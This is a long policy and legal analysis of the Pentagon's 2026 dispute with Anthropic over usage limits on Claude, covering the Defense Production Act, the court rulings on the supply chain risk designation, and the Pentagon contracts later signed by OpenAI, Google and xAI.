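On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. The phone ran an older system that Apple could open without writing new software, so the request required less of Apple than the one in California. The ruling did not bind any other court.

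The California dispute ended without a ruling. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that the method had worked and asked the court to cancel the order. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 for the method, and the Washington Post later identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, an Australian company.

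The government may have had this alternative sooner than it said. A 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit did not ask its outside suppliers for help until shortly before the court application, although the unit's chief knew that one supplier had nearly finished a method. When the method worked, another official was unhappy that it ended the lawsuit, because he had wanted a precedent that would apply to other phones.

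The FBI dropped its demand only once it no longer needed Apple. Apple was also hard to punish because it sold mainly to the public and earned well over half its revenue abroad. The only immediate threat it faced was a penalty for contempt of court, which no judge had yet imposed. A defence supplier would have had to worry about its other contracts. The case left open whether a court can make a company write software against its will, and Congress has not settled the matter since. Just as the FBI hired the Australian firm, a state refused by an AI lab could buy from another lab, or remove the safeguards from a model whose files it already holds.

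### What the Defense Production Act allows

The FBI had to use the All Writs Act of 1789 because Congress had never given it a specific power to make companies write code. In 2026 the Pentagon could cite the Defense Production Act, which was written to compel industry. It could therefore claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, the category in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest. Whether that claim holds depends on what the Defense Production Act covers.

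Only part of the original Act survives. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, along with the powers over wages, prices and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government could not rely on the Act to take over a lab's data centres today. Such a seizure might even fall into Jackson's weakest category of presidential power, since Congress once granted the power to requisition property and then let it expire.

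Title I of the Defense Production Act remains, and it has two main powers. The government routinely uses one of them, the power over priorities. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that when an agency puts a rating on a contract, the supplier must fill it ahead of lower-rated or unrated work. Suppose a lab's computers can handle 100 units of work a day, its ordinary customers use 95 and the Pentagon places a rated order for 20. The lab must serve the Pentagon in full and cut the others to 80. The Act protects it from lawsuits by the customers it turns away. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, so the penalty would threaten executives personally more than it would hurt the company's finances.

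The power over allocations goes further, letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The government used it in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, but has rarely used it since. In principle the government could use this power to direct chips away from a lab's training run, though it can turn to export-control law if it wants a model held back.

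The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a condition on these powers. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military could not get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under the statute, this condition applies when the government controls general distribution to civilians, so it may not protect a lab that receives a single order. Where it does apply, a government with several good labs to choose from could more easily replace one that refuses, but would find it harder to argue that the lab's model is scarce.

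The government had already used the Act on AI companies in a milder way. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required labs to report on their training runs and safety tests under Title VII, which lets the government collect information. That precedent makes it hard for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but requiring a lab to report what a model can do is very different from requiring it to supply one on the government's terms.

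### Whether the Act could change a model

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two demands the government might make of a lab like Anthropic. The government could demand the existing model without the contract's usage restrictions, or it could demand that the lab retrain the model to remove safeguards learned in training. Rozenshtein wrote during the February dispute, before the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act in favour of a supply chain risk designation, as Lawfare reported.

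The dispute over contract terms depends mainly on whether a model offered on different terms is a different product. The government can argue that it is the same product because the weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does) stay the same. It can add that the allocation power expressly covers the conditions on which a service is supplied. Anthropic can answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them.

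Federal regulations give the lab some protection by letting a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so this protection depends on another part of the same government. Rozenshtein quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

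Claude Gov complicates Anthropic's answer because its looser guardrails suggest that the restrictions can be separated from the product. Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon contract had always included the two limits Hegseth wanted removed, so at least those were among Anthropic's usual terms.

Forced retraining is harder to defend as a change of terms, because the lab would have to make a model that does not yet exist. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency have interpreted it as letting the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. The Act also counts the development of a critical technology as a service, and the government could argue that retraining qualifies.

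James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, takes the narrower view. He argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to let the government order products a company does not ordinarily supply. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports him, since under it judges want clear wording from Congress before they let officials use a statute for a power of great economic or political importance. The government replies that Congress passed the Act to let it direct the economy.

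Apple's case is the nearest precedent, and Rozenshtein finds support in it for both sides. The government would have a stronger legal case than the FBI did, because the Defense Production Act grants a power to compel, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps. But the Brooklyn judge objected to giving the government authority that Congress had chosen not to confer, and a court might object to forced retraining for the same reason.

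A lab could also claim that choosing how its model behaves is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that some of the choices platforms make about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends to algorithms. No court has decided whether it covers training a model.

Even a lawful order to retrain a model might not produce a good one. Some Apple engineers told the New York Times in March 2016 that they would rather resign than write the FBI's software. The government can order a company to do the work, but it can't stop the staff from leaving. It would also struggle to tell whether a poorly retrained model resulted from sabotage or honest difficulty.

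AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts called such a use of the law unprecedented and expected legal challenges. Because disobeying an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, roughly as the steel makers did. Judges can sometimes suspend an order within days.

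That would protect a lab better against forced retraining, which takes time, than against the loss of its usage restrictions, which could take effect the same afternoon. If the army used the model to choose targets that week, a later ruling could not undo it. A lab that complies under a formal order can tell its staff and customers that it had no choice, and it has something definite to challenge in court. It has neither advantage if the government only threatens an order. Baker has noted that a government can sometimes get results from a power without using it, and Rozenshtein suspects that legal uncertainty may itself have been the aim in February.

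In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This may not restrict presidents much, because they declare national emergencies on their own authority and keep dozens in force for years.

Congress has so far passed only a short extension of the Act. Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) that moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). On 3 December, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that senators were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, which had included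 the Act's previous extension.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse in 1991, as the Gulf War began, President George H. W. Bush used older laws to give military orders priority. One of them, from 1948, lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Truman could have tried to use it to seize the steel mills. The law covers "articles or materials", so a court would first have to decide whether an AI model is either.

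## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 instead of using the Defense Production Act against it. Anthropic sued in two courts. By the autumn it had won in one and lost in the other, and the loss was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She had both sides' emails, the government's internal memos and sworn declarations from Anthropic's staff, and the government did not contest most of the facts she relied on.

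### The contract and the two exceptions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security staff used Claude Gov, the version with looser guardrails. Its usage policy let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

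Both limits existed only in the contract. According to Lin, once Anthropic hands a model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the limits without the company noticing. But it spent months trying to remove them, which suggests that officials expected to obey the contract.

The argument began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

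In a 9 January memo, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken his own written policy. The memo constrained him only weakly, since he could have waived it as easily as Anthropic could have amended its usage policy.

### The argument over a veto

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability. Congress and the courts limit surveillance and the use of force, and officers answer to an elected president. A supplier that adds its own limits replaces the judgement of people voters can remove with that of its executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

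This argument holds even if the department does not want to do what the contract forbids. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it is unclear exactly what terms such as "mass surveillance" cover, and an officer who has to interpret them in a crisis loses time. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

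Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Still, a commander who hears that a supplier has questioned one operation has some reason to worry about its support for later ones.

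Anthropic gave a separate reason for each exception. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei had told Michael that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to.

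The company also denied wanting a veto. Amodei said the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. Anyone who disliked the exceptions could buy a different model, and as far as Anthropic knew, they had not affected any mission.

The charge of a veto would be much stronger if the Pentagon could not replace Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and a company that withholds one tool among several does not stop an operation. But if every leading lab insisted on the same two exceptions, the labs would be setting a rule that Congress had not passed. Anthropic's reliability argument applies only until someone builds a model that is reliable enough, while its surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve.

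### From the ultimatum to the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not say that its models were unsafe or insecure. Amodei refused his terms on 26 February, the day before the 5 p.m. deadline.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the big cloud companies that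 sell access to Claude, which also sell to the military.

Anthropic answered that evening that the secretary had no legal power to give such an order. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

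The two sides never reached a deal. On 4 March, the press published a message Amodei had written to his staff on the evening of 27 February, which called much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying "straight up lies". The day after it was published, he apologised for its tone and offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost until the Pentagon found a replacement.

### Two laws and two courts

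The lawyers' summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the department had sent two letters, each citing a different law. Congress passed the older law in 2010, out of concern that globalised manufacturing had left military networks open to attack. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, dates from 2018. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only intelligence contracts.

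| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the government can exclude the supplier from | Contracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts; in this case, work for the Pentagon, including through contractors |
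| Where Anthropic could sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic sued in both places on 9 March, and it needed to win both cases to get back into the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin, a judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic and switch to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal. In August Lin made her decision permanent.

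The judge first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The two exceptions had been in place throughout the relationship, while the Pentagon gave Anthropic high-level clearances and praised its models. No official had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in the same posts that announced the punishment. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had increased.

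The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin thought the government's own brief weakened this argument. Government lawyers had written that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which she took to mean that the government would have found the same risk even if the company had accepted the terms.

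If she was right, giving in offered less protection than it seemed to. In the Russian cases, what an owner lost by defying the state depended on how much more risk a defiant owner ran than a loyal one. Suppose a lab has 100 at stake and an 80% chance of punishment if it refuses. If complying removes the risk, refusing raises its expected loss by 80. If complying still leaves a 30% chance of punishment, refusing raises it by only 50. But the brief is weak evidence of what officials would have done. Michael was still trying to sign a contract on the day the designation arrived, which suggests an agreement would have ended the matter.

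Lin held that Congress had meant the 2010 law to cover covert attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. Michael had claimed on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim and wrote only about the risk in future model updates. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and it argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

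Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also became evidence in court that the designation was a pretext, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential, and days later Hegseth called the company a danger. A state that expects to defend its threats before a judge has to choose them more carefully.

The department had also skipped required steps. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he discussed none in his letters. The government admitted that no statute supported his order to contractors.

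Anthropic lost on one argument, based on the 1952 steel seizure case, that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this clearly enough. She protected Anthropic on free speech and fair procedure grounds, so a president who ended the government's use of a model quietly, with notice and without insults, might well succeed.

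### The appeals court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a judge's interference with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

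Amodei's own words helped the government's case. On 5 March he had reassured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, and the judges quoted this as a sign that the damage was limited. They cited the remark in his leaked message that Claude had reached second place in the App Store as evidence that the refusal had done the company some good. They also quoted his phrase "straight up lies" as a public statement, although he had written it to his staff. A company that plays down a penalty to keep its customers makes it harder to convince a judge that it urgently needs relief.

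At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court joined the two petitions.

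On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, which it called "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas based his opinion on the wording of the 2018 law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. Because the law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, Katsas held that the supplier's motives do not matter, though he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch in the models it delivers. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot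 use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The two courts differed on the technology. Lin asked what Anthropic could do to a model already running on a military network, and the answer was nothing. She added that the Pentagon tests every new version before installing it. Katsas considered all the models the Pentagon would need over the years. On his approach, almost any lab could count as a risk, because every lab chooses how its next model behaves.

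Anthropic had also argued that Hegseth should have considered a milder measure. Katsas thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break", since the alternative was examining every use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. This partly answers Dunbar's point, because a government that stops buying a model can still receive it inside other companies' products.

The judges disagreed most sharply about why the Pentagon had acted. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential. Lin had reviewed a wider set of actions, including posts by Trump and Hegseth, and the language of those posts was her best evidence of retaliation. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her reading of the 2010 law, which has a narrower definition,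 but did not regard her decision as controlling.

If Lin is right about the motive, the Constitution protects a lab when the state punishes it for arguing in public, so a lab that is considering refusal has a reason to refuse openly. On Katsas's view, refusing an essential term is enough to justify exclusion, even if the lab refuses quietly.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which do not include a contractor honestly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

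Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless, because Anthropic got a hearing later and failed to change his mind.

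*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November, while the petition was still undecided, that the court would grant it. Morse's evidence is that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample. The designation remains in force while the judges decide.

### Who supported Anthropic in court

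Apple's competitors backed it in court in 2016, but the docket for Anthropic's Washington case in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no brief from a rival AI lab in its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. Technology trade associations, former service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs. Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act, filed one for Anthropic, so he is no longer a neutral commentator on the dispute.

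The trade associations told Lin's court that companies had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen, and that any of their members could face similar treatment without findings or a hearing. Rival labs had the same reason to worry, but OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

The $200 million agreement was the smallest part of what Anthropic put at risk. In a sworn declaration, the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These forecasts assume that every measure stays in place, including the order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Reuters reported that, according to the company, the designation has already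 cost it billions.

The losses Lin said had already happened were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, investors raised similar concerns, and defence contractors began reviewing whether to keep using Claude.

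Her injunction probably prevented most of the forecast loss, because the widest measures lasted only four weeks. If those measures would have cost $3 billion, spread evenly over the rest of 2026, the 27 days from Trump's post to the injunction would have cost about $260 million. The actual losses were surely less even, since a customer who leaves in the first week may not come back. Yahoo had no comparable relief while it waited for its appeal in 2008.

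Despite these losses, Anthropic gained attention by refusing. Amodei told staff on 27 February that the public and the media saw them as "the heroes", and Claude's App Store ranking rose. The trade publication Digiday, which the D.C. Circuit quoted, suggested that walking away from the contract might be Silicon Valley's best marketing in years. People who download an app during a week of headlines may not keep using it or pay for it, so the ranking is weak evidence of revenue.

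Anthropic's later growth is better evidence, and the government's lawyers cited reports from April and June that its revenue was growing, as well as its higher valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her objection is fair for Trump's ban and the order to contractors, but the designation under the 2018 law was in force the whole time. Anthropic's growth in those months suggests that it could bear exclusion from Pentagon work, though better models would have raised its revenue in any case.

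The designation may also cost Anthropic more business than its legal scope suggests. It does not cover work that contractors do for other customers. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors may find it cheaper to use a different model for everything than to prove to the Pentagon which staff used Claude for what.

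### How the government managed without Claude

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which runs shared technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that same Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security followed. On 2 March, after the order to stop had gone out, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

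The Pentagon kept Claude the longest, although it had called the risk unacceptable. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove it. Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that this was contradictory, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The planned timetable gives only a rough indication of how much work the switch involved. Contractors reported having to redesign products built around Claude, but the partner that served the Food and Drug Administration found another model within weeks.

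Accounts differed on whether the Pentagon had ended its relationship with Anthropic. The appeals court wrote in April that the department had cancelled its contracts with the company. Government lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still running, which she attributed to her injunction.

The government also wanted Anthropic's next model. On 7 April the company announced Mythos and a project to use it to defend computer systems, and offered the model to government partners. Senior White House officials met Amodei ten days later to discuss working together. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the department was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model weeks after Hegseth had ruled that the company's products endangered the department's systems.

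Lin treated this as further proof that officials did not believe their own risk finding, but it is also evidence of bargaining power. Hegseth could replace Claude for general work because other labs offered similar models. Mythos seems to have been harder to match, and the government was willing to deal with a company it had blacklisted to get it.

### What each side came away with

By November the measures of February and March had fared very differently:

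| Measure | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Never | The Pentagon only threatened it |
| Trump's ban on use by all federal agencies | 27 February to 26 March | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | 27 February to 26 March | The government conceded that it had no statutory basis |
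| Designation under the 2010 law | 3 to 26 March | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Since 3 March | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

Anthropic kept its two exceptions, and the courts never ordered it to change a model or a contract. It had been ready to give up nearly everything else in its usage policy for the Pentagon, so it was defending quite a narrow position. The exceptions also stop applying to the Pentagon once it stops using Claude. Their effect on how the American military uses AI therefore depends on whether other suppliers insist on similar ones.

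Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and with it much of its business with defence contractors. Under the bargaining model, an all-or-nothing rule leads to this outcome when each side prefers its outside option to the other's terms. Hegseth could turn to other labs, and Anthropic had a large commercial business. Over the following months, the Pentagon tried to worsen Anthropic's outside option, but the courts let the Pentagon keep only the measures that concerned its own purchases.

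The government did not get Claude without limits, but it got rid of a supplier it no longer wanted, and other labs were willing to sell to it. If the September ruling survives, the government also has a precedent that lets a defence secretary treat a refused contract term as a security risk. That precedent may be worth more to the Pentagon than Claude, because it makes refusal riskier for the next lab before talks begin.

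## What OpenAI, Google and other AI companies agreed to

The Pentagon had already replaced a reluctant AI supplier eight years before it excluded Anthropic, when Google gave up a much smaller contract.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied part of the software, reportedly for about $9 million at first. When the work became widely known inside the company in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

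Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. The protest shifted that work to a company that had no such objections.

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. Employees who objected when it negotiated classified access for its Gemini models in April 2026 could therefore no longer appeal to the company's own rule. More than 560 of them signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and news of the deal broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signatories made up about 0.3% of the workforce, compared with nearly 5% for the protesters of 2018, when the company was less than half as large.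 Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders would not reverse course this time.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI named three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026): no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are the limits that Anthropic had refused to give up. But the contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", language that Anthropic would accept only with exceptions. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi called the demand for that language highly unusual.

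The published clauses do not support the claim by Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that OpenAI's conditions were functionally identical to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected.

Anthropic's exception ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes that policy itself. Its current directive, 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement, testing and senior review, but does not ban autonomous weapons outright.

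OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published text partly supports this reading, since it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the date appears in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control has no date. This may soon matter because in June President Trump told Hegseth to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

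The surveillance clause was weaker at first. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information without saying how much constraint would be enough. American agencies can often lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such records for millions of people. Amodei had complained about this gap in the law.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the department buys. Using purchased data this way is often legal, so within three days the Pentagon had accepted a limit beyond the law, although its stated objection to Anthropic was that a supplier should not add such limits. The new clause is still qualified by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate".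 If an agency collects an American's messages while targeting a foreigner, American law treats the collection as incidental, and the department could argue that the clause does not cover it. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

### Who enforces the limits

OpenAI accepted looser wording than Anthropic, but its terms are stronger on enforcement. Anthropic had no means of checking whether its strict terms were followed. OpenAI has some, because it runs its models in the cloud and controls its "safety stack", the filters and classifiers that check requests and answers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

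These checks have gaps. A classifier can detect a request to match names with addresses, but it often cannot determine whether the data was obtained under a warrant or from a broker. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board the device, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That argument covers drones with no connection, but a drone with a data link could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

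A larger difficulty is that the government now treats this kind of control as a threat. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the military depends on. OpenAI's right to update its classifiers lets it modify the system, and blocking a request arguably degrades it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI can shape future versions of its model, which is what worried Judge Katsas, but it can also change its filters while the military is using the system.

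The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's terms so soon after rejecting Anthropic's for several reasons. OpenAI's weapons clause defers to the department's own policy, so Hegseth could sign it without giving the company a veto. Personal hostility may also have played a part. Under the bargaining model, a third possible reason is that Hegseth needed to show he could replace Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just banished while using its model on classified networks.

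### Google, xAI and the single-vendor problem

On 27 April Google amended its Pentagon contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware reported that Google had joined OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, in granting the Pentagon broad classified access. Google called itself part of a "broad consortium" of labs and cloud companies in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

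Google's terms are reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its own settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Only OpenAI has published its main clauses, so the entries for Google are based on press reports.

| Term | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI | Google |
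|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Reportedly no restriction like Anthropic's |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Reportedly no restriction like Anthropic's |
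| Safety filters | Looser model for government; no changes after delivery | OpenAI decides | Google adjusts them on request |
| Means of checking use | None after delivery | Cloud monitoring and cleared staff | Not public |

By late April the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so Google had less bargaining power than OpenAI did in February. The order of the deals fits the bargaining model, although Google may have cared less about the limits. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. Each new agreement makes it easier for the department to do without any one of these labs, including those that have signed.

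In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from one project, a $100 million prize contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The withdrawal caused no public fight. A company that stays out of a contest isn't telling the military how to use a product the military has bought, and the Pentagon can continue with the other entrants. Companies may therefore find it much easier to stay out of a project than to put a usage restriction in a contract, even when they have the same concern in both cases.

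### Why labs do not refuse together

If all the leading labs insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have no good substitute. Suppose two labs can supply the Pentagon, whose business is worth 20 in total. If both keep a limit, the Pentagon accepts it and splits the business, so each lab earns 10. Each also values the limit at 6, but loses that value if the other lab drops the limit, since the military then has a model without it.

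| | The other lab keeps the limit | The other lab drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the limit | 10 + 6 = 16 | 0 |
| Lab drops the limit | 20 | 10 |

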